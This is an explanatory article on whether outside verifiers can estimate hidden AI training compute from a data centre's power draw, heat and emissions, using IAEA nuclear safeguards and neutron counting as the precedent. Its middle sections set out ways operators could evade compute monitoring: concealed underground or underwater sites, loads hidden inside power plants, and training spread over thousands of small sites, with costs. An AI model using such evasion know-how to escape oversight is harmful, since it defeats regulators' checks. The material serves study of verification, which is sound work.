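# Estimating hidden AI training compute from a data centre's emissions, with nuclear safeguards as the precedent

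## Passive measurement, training compute and reasoning from effects to causes

Passive measurement means recording what an object or site gives off by itself, such as heat, radiation or electrical noise, without irradiating, opening or querying it. Nuclear inspectors use it to check how much plutonium or uranium a state holds. Some researchers who study AI regulation want to use it on data centres, the buildings full of computer chips where companies train AI models and run them for customers.

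A verifier, the party that checks compliance with a rule, wants to know how many arithmetic operations an operator used to train a model in the data centre it runs. The verifier is outside the building and can measure only the power flowing in, the heat flowing out and any stray electromagnetic signals from the machines. The question is whether these measurements determine the number of operations, or at least set an upper limit on it.

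### What nuclear safeguards check

The precedent is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to check whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, covering all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each of these states declares to the agency what material it holds and where.

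The IAEA safeguards glossary lists three things that inspectors try to detect in such a state. The first is the diversion of declared material from peaceful use to a bomb or to unknown purposes. The second is undeclared production at a declared site, as when an operator secretly puts uranium targets in a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them to produce plutonium, and removes them. The third is undeclared material and activities anywhere on the state's territory.

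An inspector can test whether a declaration is correct by going to a known room, picking a known can and comparing a measurement with the number on the label. It is harder to establish that the declaration is complete, because there is no known can to measure for material it leaves out. The IAEA long concentrated on declared sites. It changed course in the 1990s, after undeclared material was found at undeclared locations in states with comprehensive agreements, and in 1997 its board approved a model "additional protocol" that gives inspectors more information and access in states that accept it. The agency still cannot confirm completeness in every state. For 2024, according to an IAEA text republished by Energy Jobline (2025), it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For the 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force,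 it could draw that conclusion only for declared material.

Inspectors also need to know how large an error matters. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out: 8 kg for plutonium, and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The agency also sets deadlines for detecting a diversion. It estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but would need one to three months if the plutonium were still in spent reactor fuel. For highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. The IAEA (2026) reported telling Iran in July 2025 that verification of the country's declared stock was already overdue.

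Most IAEA safeguards work happens inside the facilities being inspected. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency uses passive measurement mainly as a form of non-destructive assay, which measures the amount or composition of nuclear material without altering or sampling it. The classic example is counting the neutrons that plutonium emits. Inspectors also need seals and cameras because a measurement is reliable only if they know what is in front of the detector. The IAEA's glossary lists several ways to deceive them, including dummy fuel assemblies, false records, and material borrowed from another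 plant for the duration of an inspection.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

An AI verifier would want to measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this metric because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two ways to calculate it.

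One starts from the model. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it trains on text cut into short pieces called tokens. When the model processes one token, each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2N operations for N active parameters. The "backward pass", which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4N. Over D training tokens the total is:

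training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The word "active" matters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. For that model the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. A detailed count, which includes the extra compute needed for long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues put the difference at about 6 per cent and recommend the simple formula for most purposes.

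The other calculation starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a workload achieves. In language-model training it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for results from other chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about 67 days. An outsider who knew the chip count and the 67 days, but not the utilisation, would have to allow for a threefold range, from 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (at 20 per cent) to 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (at 60 per cent).

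The two methods give similar totals when a developer discloses everything, but can differ by up to a factor of two when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. That is reasonable accuracy for an estimate, but it makes enforcement difficult, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, because a regulator who finds a twofold mismatch in a company's figures cannot easily attribute it to fraud. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance.

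A verifier outside the building has to use the hardware formula, because a power meter does not measure parameters or tokens. The formula's weakness is that it counts every operation the chips perform, which can include serving, or running a trained model to produce outputs (most of the literature calls this "inference"). Even within training, people disagree about which operations count. Erben and colleagues would include computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters and leave out the generation of synthetic training data by other models. Yet a recital of the EU's AI law lists synthetic data generation among the techniques that enhance a model's capabilities, which suggests that it belongs in the total. Two analysts could therefore agree on every operation a building performed and still report different figures for training compute.

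### The legal thresholds

Two laws impose duties on AI developers when training exceeds a set number of operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that since 1 January 2026 the law has applied to large developers above that threshold, meaning those with revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding year. The count includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. At 40 per cent utilisation, Meta's cluster would pass the EU threshold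 in about 18 days and the Californian one in just under six months.

Neither threshold appears to have changed in 2026, though an internal Commission note made a review of the European one a priority for the year, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February. Bertuzzi wrote on 9 April in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, but it can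 only recommend changes. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Both thresholds depend on the developer's own count of operations. SB 53 lost a planned requirement for independent audits, according to the same committee analysis. The Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers help only indirectly in checking the operation count. A regulator can demand documents and compare figures, but Erben and colleagues concede that such comparison would not detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require access to the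 hardware. As one cross-check, they suggest inferring chip-hours from a training run's electricity use, and operations from the chip-hours. However, the Commission's February note listed energy reporting among the matters to set aside.

The two worries about cheating correspond to those in nuclear safeguards. A provider may under-report a declared run, which is a failure of correctness, or not declare a run at all, which is a failure of completeness. A declared data centre that officially serves customers but also trains a large model is the equivalent of a misused reactor.

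### Forward problems and inverse problems

An engineer who knows a data centre's chips and the job they are running can calculate how much power the building will draw. This is a forward problem, which runs from cause to effect. Working back from electricity to operations is an inverse problem, since it means inferring which chips and which job produced the power draw.

The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the standard test for such problems in the early twentieth century. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, only one solution fits the data, and the solution is stable, meaning that a small error in the data causes only a small error in the answer. Otherwise, the problem is ill-posed.

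Somebody pours a cup of coffee at 80 °C in a 20 °C kitchen, and the temperature difference halves every 20 minutes. The forward problem, predicting the coffee's temperature at a given time, is easy. After 20 minutes the coffee is at 50 °C. At that point the inverse problem, working out when the coffee was poured from its temperature, is easy too. A reading of 50 °C means 20 minutes have passed, and a thermometer that is off by half a degree shifts the answer by about half a minute.

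This inference can become harder in three ways. First, there may be no answer. A reading of 19 °C fits no pouring time because coffee does not cool below room temperature, so either the thermometer or the assumption about the kitchen must be wrong. Second, the answer is no longer unique if the observer is unsure about the mug. In an insulated mug, where the temperature difference halves every 40 minutes, the coffee also reads 50 °C, but 40 minutes after pouring. Third, the answer becomes less stable as the coffee cools. At 21 °C the best estimate is 118 minutes, but the same half-degree error now allows anything from 106 to 138. A better thermometer would fix the instability, but the observer would need some other kind of information to tell which mug was used.

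*Solution of Multivariate Inverse Radiation Transport Problems* (Mattingly, Mitchell and colleagues, 2010) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, infers the make-up of an unknown radioactive source from outside it. Analysts solve this inverse problem by repeatedly solving the forward problem. They guess the source's make-up, calculate the radiation it would send to the detector, compare the result with the measurement, and adjust the guess until the mismatch is as small as they can make it. A good fit does not prove that the guess is right. Gamma rays from plutonium carry information mainly about its outer surface, so gamma data alone constrain the answer weakly. Adding neutron measurements, which are more sensitive to the whole volume, improves the estimate. The analysts also have to restrict the shapes they consider, because the problem would be intractable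 if the object could have any shape.

A verifier may not need the exact total, because the legal question is only whether it exceeds a threshold. A bound can settle that even where the inverse problem has no unique solution. Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so Meta's cluster could have performed at most about 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 67 days of 16-bit arithmetic. If the training used 16-bit arithmetic, an outsider could rule out a breach of the Californian threshold without knowing anything else about the model. In 8-bit arithmetic the same chips have about twice the peak rate, which raises the ceiling to 1.9 × 10²⁶, and the outsider can no longer rule out a breach.

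### Where the instrument sits

How much a verifier has to assume depends partly on how close its instrument can get to the data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the permission they need. A state can use some alone, others require access granted by the inspected state, and the rest depend on rules about the design of advanced chips. For passive measurement, the instrument's position matters as much as the permission, and three positions cover most proposals.

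Without anyone's consent, a remote instrument such as a satellite camera can record buildings, cooling equipment and, in the infrared, heat. Wasil and colleagues think infrared imaging is particularly promising because the heat from large computing sites is hard to hide, though they note that an operator might build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water.

An instrument at the fence or the grid connection measures all the electricity that enters the site. A verifier might install a meter there by agreement, or obtain the grid's own data by espionage. The reading includes cooling and lighting as well as computing, with every job in the building combined. Wasil and colleagues expect this total to give a reasonable approximation of the number of operations performed, but warn that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. An operator could also place the data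 centre inside a power plant, which would hide its consumption among the plant's own electricity flows.

The closest measurement comes from a sensor clamped to the power supply of a chip or server. It is still passive, since it records the current without querying the chip, but someone needs the operator's consent to enter the building and attach it. The sensor shows how one machine's power use changes from moment to moment during a job, which neither a satellite nor a site meter can isolate. That detail also means the operator gives up more privacy. A clamp covers only the machine it is attached to, so a verifier who trusts every reading still has to establish that there are no other machines.

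## Three views of what a data centre's emissions can establish

Researchers who work on checking compliance with AI rules agree that outsiders can measure signals from a data centre, but disagree about what those signals can establish. Some hold that large-scale training takes so much power and space that nobody can hide it. Others would use power and heat readings mainly to check what an operator has already declared. A 2026 proposal starts from the more sceptical claim that even a perfect count of operations would reveal too little about whether an operator is following the rules.

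Some researchers have contributed to more than one of these views. Lennart Heim, for example, co-wrote a leading statement of the case that training is easy to detect and two of the studies that give emissions a smaller role.

### Large-scale training is too big to hide

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared what a developer needs to build an AI model. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, which makes them hard to control. Chips are physical objects, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them. Amazon's cloud division, for example, had announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kW, so the cluster needs more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage and cooling.

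A large data centre can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and its owner has to obtain permits and a power supply. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the largest class, above roughly 100 MW, existed in 2023. An analyst could examine that many sites one by one. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could use satellite imagery and similar intelligence to judge other countries' AI capabilities and their compliance with future agreements.

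They also acknowledge that an operator might still conceal a site, although nobody had yet shown that an AI supercomputer could be hidden underground. Finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it either. To identify them, an outsider would need the owner to report how the machines are used and to separate AI work from the other computing that most data centres do. On this view, an outsider can establish only where a large training run could happen and roughly how fast it could go.

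In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) repeats the strong form of the claim, that frontier-scale data centres "cannot be hidden" because grid monitoring and satellite images would reveal their power use and size. But most of the paper is about a way to train large models without such a data centre.

Chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly, over links that carry 400 gigabits per second or more. In the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends out a compressed summary of what changed. The sites average their changes and continue training. In theory this works with less than 100 megabits per second, which a household internet connection can provide.

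Rahman simulated an operator who spreads a run over many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100 chips. That is the lowest registration limit in any published proposal. The operator has about two years to finish. The cheapest arrangements were:

| Training compute reached | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (limit in a proposed treaty) | 2 | 16 H100 | $1.6 million |
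| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 34 | 16 GH200 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 50 A100 | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (Californian threshold) | 4,706 | 16 H100 | $3.8 billion |

The compute figures account for the inefficiency of training across separate sites. In the 34-site case, the chips would perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match what 10²⁵ would achieve in a single cluster. A law that counts every training operation would therefore apply well before the run reached its target.

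At the server rating above, a site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kW. The 4,706 sites together would need nearly 100 MW, as much as a very large data centre, but no single site would stand out in a heat image or in the grid's records. Rahman concludes that thermal and electrical monitoring would miss them.

These results come from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, trained as at most 16 copies, and then extrapolated to up to 250 times more copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. Spreading the work over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as using one cluster, so a developer would do it only to escape regulation.

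As countermeasures, Rahman recommends a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, a limit on the memory an unregistered site may hold, and inspections at short notice. None of these is a passive measurement. They work better as the number of sites grows, because each extra site means more purchases and more staff who might talk.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already favoured tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. They argue that many data centres may soon be able to act as one, that covert sites may be hard to detect, and that the supply of advanced chips is easier to watch because only a few companies make them. They would still monitor data centres. So they accept that training leaves a large physical footprint, but they would look for it first in the chip supply.

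### Readings can check what an operator declares

If an operator declares its sites and its work, a verifier can check whether the readings fit the declaration, without having to reconstruct everything from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes this approach, with power measurements as one part of a larger system.

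They split verification, as nuclear safeguards do, into two tasks: checking declared computing, and establishing that there is no undeclared computing at known data centres or hidden ones. For these tasks they propose six largely independent layers:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps, which intercept the data that chips exchange
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
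- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The sensor layer works like an audit. To check that the operator has described the declared jobs accurately, the verifier re-runs parts of them on computers it trusts. It then adds up the operations in the declared jobs and compares the sum with the total estimated from the sensor readings. Suppose an operator declares a month of serving that comes to 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the re-runs support the declaration. If the power readings also imply about 9 × 10²⁴, there is little room for a large secret training run. If they imply 1.5 × 10²⁵, the operator has to explain the difference.

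Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a chip's rate of operations from outside is imprecise and that the methods are incomplete. Small error margins might require a sensor on every data-centre chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. A verifier that accepted larger errors could use far fewer, perhaps one per rack of servers.

They put satellite images, and attempts to tell training from serving by overall power draw, in a lower category of supplementary methods. An operator could evade these methods even if the verifier used them well, or the methods might meet only part of the verifier's needs. They may still make evasion harder. For example, an operator who builds a data centre underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that have done such work, and somebody there might report it.

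Erben and colleagues apply the same idea to the AI Act in one of six studies on general-purpose AI that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) released in October 2025. Their proposed check of reported operations against energy use is less demanding than RAND's because the regulator would not install a meter. The energy figures would come from the technical documentation that the Act requires or from the company's environmental reporting, so the regulator would be comparing two figures from the same company. This can expose a mistake or a careless lie, but not consistently falsified figures. Erben and colleagues, whose opinions are their own and not the Commission's, would keep satellite images and energy tracking as a last resort for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud, because they consider wider use intrusive.

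In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a site's overall power use reveals very little about its computations but can help to expose a data centre that a state has not declared. A verifier could compare the state's list of data centres with what it knows about the state's electricity grid, and look for large loads that the list does not explain.

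States keep the details of their grids secret because grids are strategic targets. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing the state's description with the verifier's own estimates inside a secure computer system that reports only whether they agree. Even this system might leak information, since a verifier could choose its inputs so that the answers revealed more about the grid than the state intended, and the state could learn how much the verifier already knew.

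Harack and colleagues rely on other tools to check the computing itself. Chips or network equipment would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that can later confirm what the data was without revealing it at the time. The operator would later submit the data to a neutral data centre that both sides trust, which would check it against the codes and test whether the work followed the rules. They think such a system could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

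### Totals reveal too little about the work

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working draft by Cankaya, gives examples of rules that rival states might want to check, including reporting every AI system during and after training, deploying only approved systems, and banning certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training compute nor the split between training and serving would be enough to verify such rules.

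An operator could run an approved model for ordinary customers during the day and use the same model to write fraudulent messages at night. The chips and the model would be the same, and the number of operations could be too, so even a meter that measured total operations perfectly would not detect the violation. Cankaya treats the secret use of an approved model for a banned purpose as the hardest case, and reasons that a system able to catch it could also catch secret training or the use of an unapproved model.

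The proposal is therefore to collect evidence that identifies every forward pass. Network taps would record the data moving between servers and send the verifier only a cryptographic commitment to it, while the operator would keep the data. Later the verifier would pick random samples, and the operator would have to enter the original data for them into a sealed computer system. That system would check the samples, largely by repeating the computation, and release only an answer in a format both sides had agreed on.

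Cankaya argues that random sampling is enough because a state that cheats on an agreement wants to stay undetected, and the verifier needs to catch it only once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain.

This design includes emissions monitoring for security. Sensors would raise an alarm if the servers gave off suspicious radio or sound signals, which might be carrying secrets out of the building. The sensors would not estimate how much computing had taken place.

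This extra detail requires much deeper access. Guards or cameras would have to watch the equipment continuously, and inspectors would have to check how the taps were wired. Cankaya thinks the system could in principle use off-the-shelf parts and fit existing data centres, ideally for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about taps. They warn that intercepting all communication between chips would require changes to proprietary equipment, some of it packaged with the chips, and that taps placed further from the chips would capture only part of the traffic.

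Cankaya's objection applies most clearly to rules about how people build and use AI. Under a law such as the EU AI Act, the total number of operations itself triggers a developer's duties, so a verifier would have reason to measure it even if they could learn nothing else from it. Scher and Thiergart, who also work at MIRI, use a compute threshold as one of their examples but describe it as a proxy. They would ideally restrict dangerous development directly, but think AI safety is not yet understood well enough to define such a rule.

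### Where the views part

Behind these positions are five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Does the signal determine the quantity?** Sastry and colleagues call computing power easy to quantify, but they mean that inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. That gives the most a site could do. Working out what it did do from its power use is another matter, and Baker and colleagues list the modelling it would need among the open research problems.

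2. **Can a verifier find the sites?** Nobody here disputes that the largest data centres are visible. The dispute is about concealed sites and small ones. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that training spread over several places will lose almost no efficiency, which would force a verifier to look for small data centres too.

3. **Can a verifier recognise training?** Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even detailed power data from inside a data centre could not yet identify the work reliably, and that was without an operator trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart expect the task to be difficult against a hostile state, but possibly feasible if the verifier gets temporary access to the operator's code and can record correctly labelled examples.

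4. **Do declarations help enough?** A declaration gives the verifier something definite to test. It also lets the operator choose what story the readings have to fit. Baker and colleagues would answer this by re-running declared work, whereas Erben and colleagues would mostly compare documents.

5. **Is the remaining error tolerable?** Baker and colleagues think that external sensors suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing is not a major concern. They expect that tolerance to shrink, because developers need less computing over time to reach a given capability while the total supply keeps growing. Cankaya leaves open how large a secret run would have to be to matter, and points to a further problem. A mismatch may come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, and a verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the agreement.

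## Does the signal determine the quantity? Weighing plutonium by its neutrons

Plutonium gives off neutrons by itself, which pass through dense material and the wall of a can. An inspector can therefore estimate how much plutonium a sealed can holds by putting it in a detector and counting the neutrons that come out. The IAEA has used some of its neutron counters for decades, according to *Modern Data Acquisition, System Design, and Analysis Techniques* (Moore, 2019).

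A simple neutron count is not enough to determine the mass of plutonium in an item, because the count also depends on the plutonium's impurities and how tightly it is packed. This is so even though plutonium is a favourable test of whether a signal can determine a hidden quantity, because physicists understand the source well and the item sits inside the instrument.

### Neutrons that come in groups and neutrons that come alone

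*Application Guide to Neutron Multiplicity Counting* (Ensslin, Harker and colleagues, 1998), a handbook from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes how neutrons arise in a plutonium item. Some come from spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without any outside cause and can release several neutrons at practically the same instant. One gram of plutonium-240 undergoes about 473 such fissions a second. About 7 per cent of them release no neutron, 23 per cent release one, 33 per cent two, 25 per cent three and 12 per cent four or more, for an average of 2.16.

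Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons plutonium, emits very few neutrons by spontaneous fission. About 47 kg of it emits as many as one gram of plutonium-240. A neutron counter therefore measures mostly plutonium-240, a minor ingredient, and the inspector has to work out how much other plutonium is present.

Plutonium also decays, far more often, by emitting alpha particles, which are clusters of two protons and two neutrons. Alpha particles cannot escape the can, but a few strike the nucleus of a light element and knock out a neutron. Each of these reactions releases a single neutron, at a time unrelated to any other. The number of neutrons released this way depends on the material's chemical composition. A million alpha particles of typical energy produce about 0.06 neutrons in oxygen, 6 in fluorine and 65 in beryllium, so a small impurity can greatly increase the number of neutrons.

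The ratio of alpha-reaction neutrons to spontaneous-fission neutrons is written α. It is zero for pure plutonium metal and between 0.4 and 0.8 for pure plutonium oxide. It can reach 30 or more for the leftovers of plutonium processing.

Finally, a neutron of either kind may hit another plutonium nucleus on its way out and split it, which releases about three more neutrons. The multiplication, M, is the number of neutrons that escape from the item for each one that started there. A few hundred grams of oxide typically have an M of about 1.04. Metal is denser, and M ranged from 1.2 to 2.0 for the metal pieces that Ensslin and colleagues discuss.

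Multiplication also depends on the plutonium's surroundings, so it can change while the mass stays the same. *Computation of Neutron Multiplicity Statistics using Deterministic Transport Methods* (Mattingly, 2010) describes a 4.4 kg plutonium ball at Los Alamos whose multiplication was about 4.4 when the ball was bare. It was about 16.3 when the ball was inside a polyethylene shell 7.6 cm thick, which sends neutrons back into the metal.

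### How a time gate separates them

The usual instrument is a well counter, a block of polyethylene with a cavity for the can and tubes of helium-3 gas around the cavity. One model for plutonium scrap has 80 tubes. A neutron from the can loses speed with each collision in the polyethylene. Once it is slow, a helium-3 nucleus in one of the tubes may capture it. The capture releases energy that ionises the gas and produces an electrical pulse. Designers of the more advanced counters aim to detect 40 to 60 per cent of the neutrons.

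A neutron's source can't be identified from a single pulse, but the timing of many pulses distinguishes fission from alpha reactions. Neutrons from one fission start together but take different paths through the polyethylene, so their pulses spread over tens of microseconds (millionths of a second). Neutrons from alpha reactions arrive at random times.

The electronics use this difference by treating every pulse as a possible member of a group. After each pulse, they pause for about 3 microseconds while the amplifiers recover, then count all further pulses for 64 microseconds. Some of those pulses come from the same fission as the first, and others arrive by chance. To measure how many arrive by chance, the electronics count for another 64 microseconds about 4 milliseconds later, when all the neutrons from the original fission have gone. Subtracting the late count from the early count gives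 the number of pulses that came from the same fission as the first.

Ensslin and colleagues give data for a 60 g sample of plutonium oxide. About 37.15 million pulses each triggered an early and a late gate. The early gates contained 12.97 million further pulses in total and the late gates 8.83 million, so chance produced about two-thirds of the apparent coincidences. The other 4.14 million were real pairs. With a test source that emits only single neutrons, the early and late gates gave the same result, as expected.

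The singles rate, S, is the number of pulses per second. The doubles rate, D, is the number of real pairs per second, and the triples rate, T, is the number of real sets of three. A fission that produces four pulses contributes six pairs and four sets of three. Conventional coincidence counters measure only S and D. Multiplicity counters also record how often a gate holds no pulses, one pulse, two pulses and so on, which lets analysts calculate T.

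### From neutrons to total plutonium

Plutonium-238 and plutonium-242 also undergo spontaneous fission, and the counter cannot tell their neutrons from those of plutonium-240. Analysts therefore express the result as a plutonium-240 effective mass, m₂₄₀. This is the mass of plutonium-240 that would give the same doubles rate as all the even-numbered isotopes in the item together:

m₂₄₀ = 2.52 × (mass of Pu-238) + (mass of Pu-240) + 1.68 × (mass of Pu-242)

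An inspector who wants the total mass of plutonium has to know what share of it each isotope makes up. Writing these shares as f₂₃₈, f₂₄₀ and f₂₄₂:

total plutonium = m₂₄₀ ÷ (2.52 f₂₃₈ + f₂₄₀ + 1.68 f₂₄₂)

The inspector has to measure the shares separately from the neutrons, and can do so with gamma spectroscopy because each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies. The correction is large. An effective mass of 40 g means 667 g of plutonium if the sum in the brackets is 0.06, but only 160 g if it is 0.25. Mattingly and colleagues point out that most of the gamma rays come from the outer layer of the item, so the inspector also has to assume that the isotopes are mixed in the same proportions throughout.

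### The point model

The equations that connect the three rates to the item are known as the point model, because they treat all the neutrons as if they started from a single point. *Point model equations for neutron correlation counting* attributes them to Böhnel. Ensslin and colleagues add that Hage derived the underlying formulas independently, also in 1985. In their notation, with k as a shorthand:

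S = F ε M νₛ₁ (1 + α)

D = ½ F ε² f_d M² [νₛ₂ + k νₛ₁ (1 + α) νᵢ₂]

T = ⅙ F ε³ f_t M³ {νₛ₃ + k [3 νₛ₂ νᵢ₂ + νₛ₁ (1 + α) νᵢ₃] + 3 k² νₛ₁ (1 + α) νᵢ₂²}

where k = (M − 1) ÷ (νᵢ₁ − 1), and:

- F is the number of spontaneous fissions per second, equal to 473 × m₂₄₀ with the mass in grams
- ε is the detection efficiency, the share of escaping neutrons that the counter detects
- M is the multiplication and α the alpha-reaction ratio, as above
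- f_d and f_t are the shares of detected pairs and sets of three that fall inside the time gate
- νₛ₁, νₛ₂ and νₛ₃ describe how many neutrons a spontaneous fission releases: the average number, the average of n(n − 1) and the average of n(n − 1)(n − 2), where n is the number released
- νᵢ₁, νᵢ₂ and νᵢ₃ are the same three averages for fissions that another neutron induces

The shorthand k is the number of induced fissions per starting neutron. Each induced fission uses up one neutron and releases νᵢ₁ new ones, a net gain of νᵢ₁ − 1. The total gain per starting neutron is M − 1, so dividing it by the gain per fission gives k.

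In the doubles equation, the term νₛ₂ represents pairs from spontaneous fission, and the other term in the brackets represents pairs from induced fission. The induced-fission term contains α because a lone neutron from an alpha reaction can split a nucleus and release a group of neutrons. The time gate removes lone neutrons that escape directly, but not the groups released when lone neutrons cause fission.

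Laboratories have measured all the ν values, and the counter's owner can measure ε, f_d and f_t. That leaves three unknowns in the item itself: F (and so the mass), α and M. A coincidence counter supplies two equations for them. Eliminating α gives:

F = [2D ÷ (ε f_d) − M (M − 1) νᵢ₂ S ÷ (νᵢ₁ − 1)] ÷ (ε M² νₛ₂)

This inverse problem does not have a unique solution, because an analyst can put any plausible M into this formula to get a mass, then solve the singles equation for a matching α.

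### Two cans with the same singles and doubles

Suppose an inspector has a counter with the settings that Ensslin and colleagues list for one of their instruments: ε = 0.533, f_d = 0.6279 and f_t = 0.3582. Spontaneous fission of plutonium-240 has νₛ₁ = 2.156, νₛ₂ = 3.825 and νₛ₃ = 5.336. For fission of plutonium-239 by fast neutrons, νᵢ₁ = 3.163, νᵢ₂ = 8.240 and νᵢ₃ = 17.321. One can holds pure oxide. Another holds less plutonium, but the material is denser and slightly impure. The equations give these rates:

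| | Pure oxide | Denser, impure oxide |
|---|---|---|
| Effective mass, m₂₄₀ | 40 g | 30 g |
| Alpha-reaction ratio, α | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Multiplication, M | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Singles per second | 34,240 | 34,260 |
| Doubles per second | 8,260 | 8,260 |
| Triples per second | 1,815 | 2,526 |

The small difference in singles comes from rounding α and M. The impure can has a quarter fewer spontaneous fissions, but its extra alpha-reaction neutrons make up for the missing singles and its extra induced fissions make up for the missing pairs.

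An inspector with only a coincidence counter has to assume one of the unknowns. If the operator says both cans contain pure oxide and the inspector sets α to 0.50, each can appears to hold 40 g of effective plutonium-240. With an isotopic factor of 0.06, that is 667 g of plutonium in each can, but one of them holds only 500 g.

Many other masses fit the same two rates. With no multiplication (M = 1), the mass would be about 51 g, and with M = 1.15 it would be about 21 g. Since M cannot be less than 1, the two rates set an upper limit of about 51 g. This limit is of little use to an inspector looking for missing plutonium, who needs a lower limit. It would be more useful to a verifier checking whether an operator stayed below a threshold.

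The triples rate shows which of the two descriptions is correct, because it rises steeply with multiplication. It is 39 per cent higher for the impure can.

Ensslin and colleagues report how this worked on real plutonium at the Livermore laboratory in California. The table gives the average error in the measured mass, followed by the spread between items (one standard deviation).

| | Two rates, α assumed | Three rates | Three rates, corrected for multiplication |
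|---|---|---|---|
| 45 oxide items | +10.0% (12.2) | −0.1% (2.2) | +0.1% (2.1) |
| 14 metal items | −21.7% (14.1) | −9.3% (4.6) | −0.1% (2.7) |

For oxide, measuring the third rate removed nearly all of the average error. The metal results stayed about 9 per cent too low because multiplication varies within a dense piece of metal. A neutron that starts deep inside is more likely to cause a fission than one that starts near the surface, but the equations assume the same chance everywhere. An empirical correction removed the error on average, but it was derived from a compilation of metal measurements that included these, so some of the agreement is to be expected.

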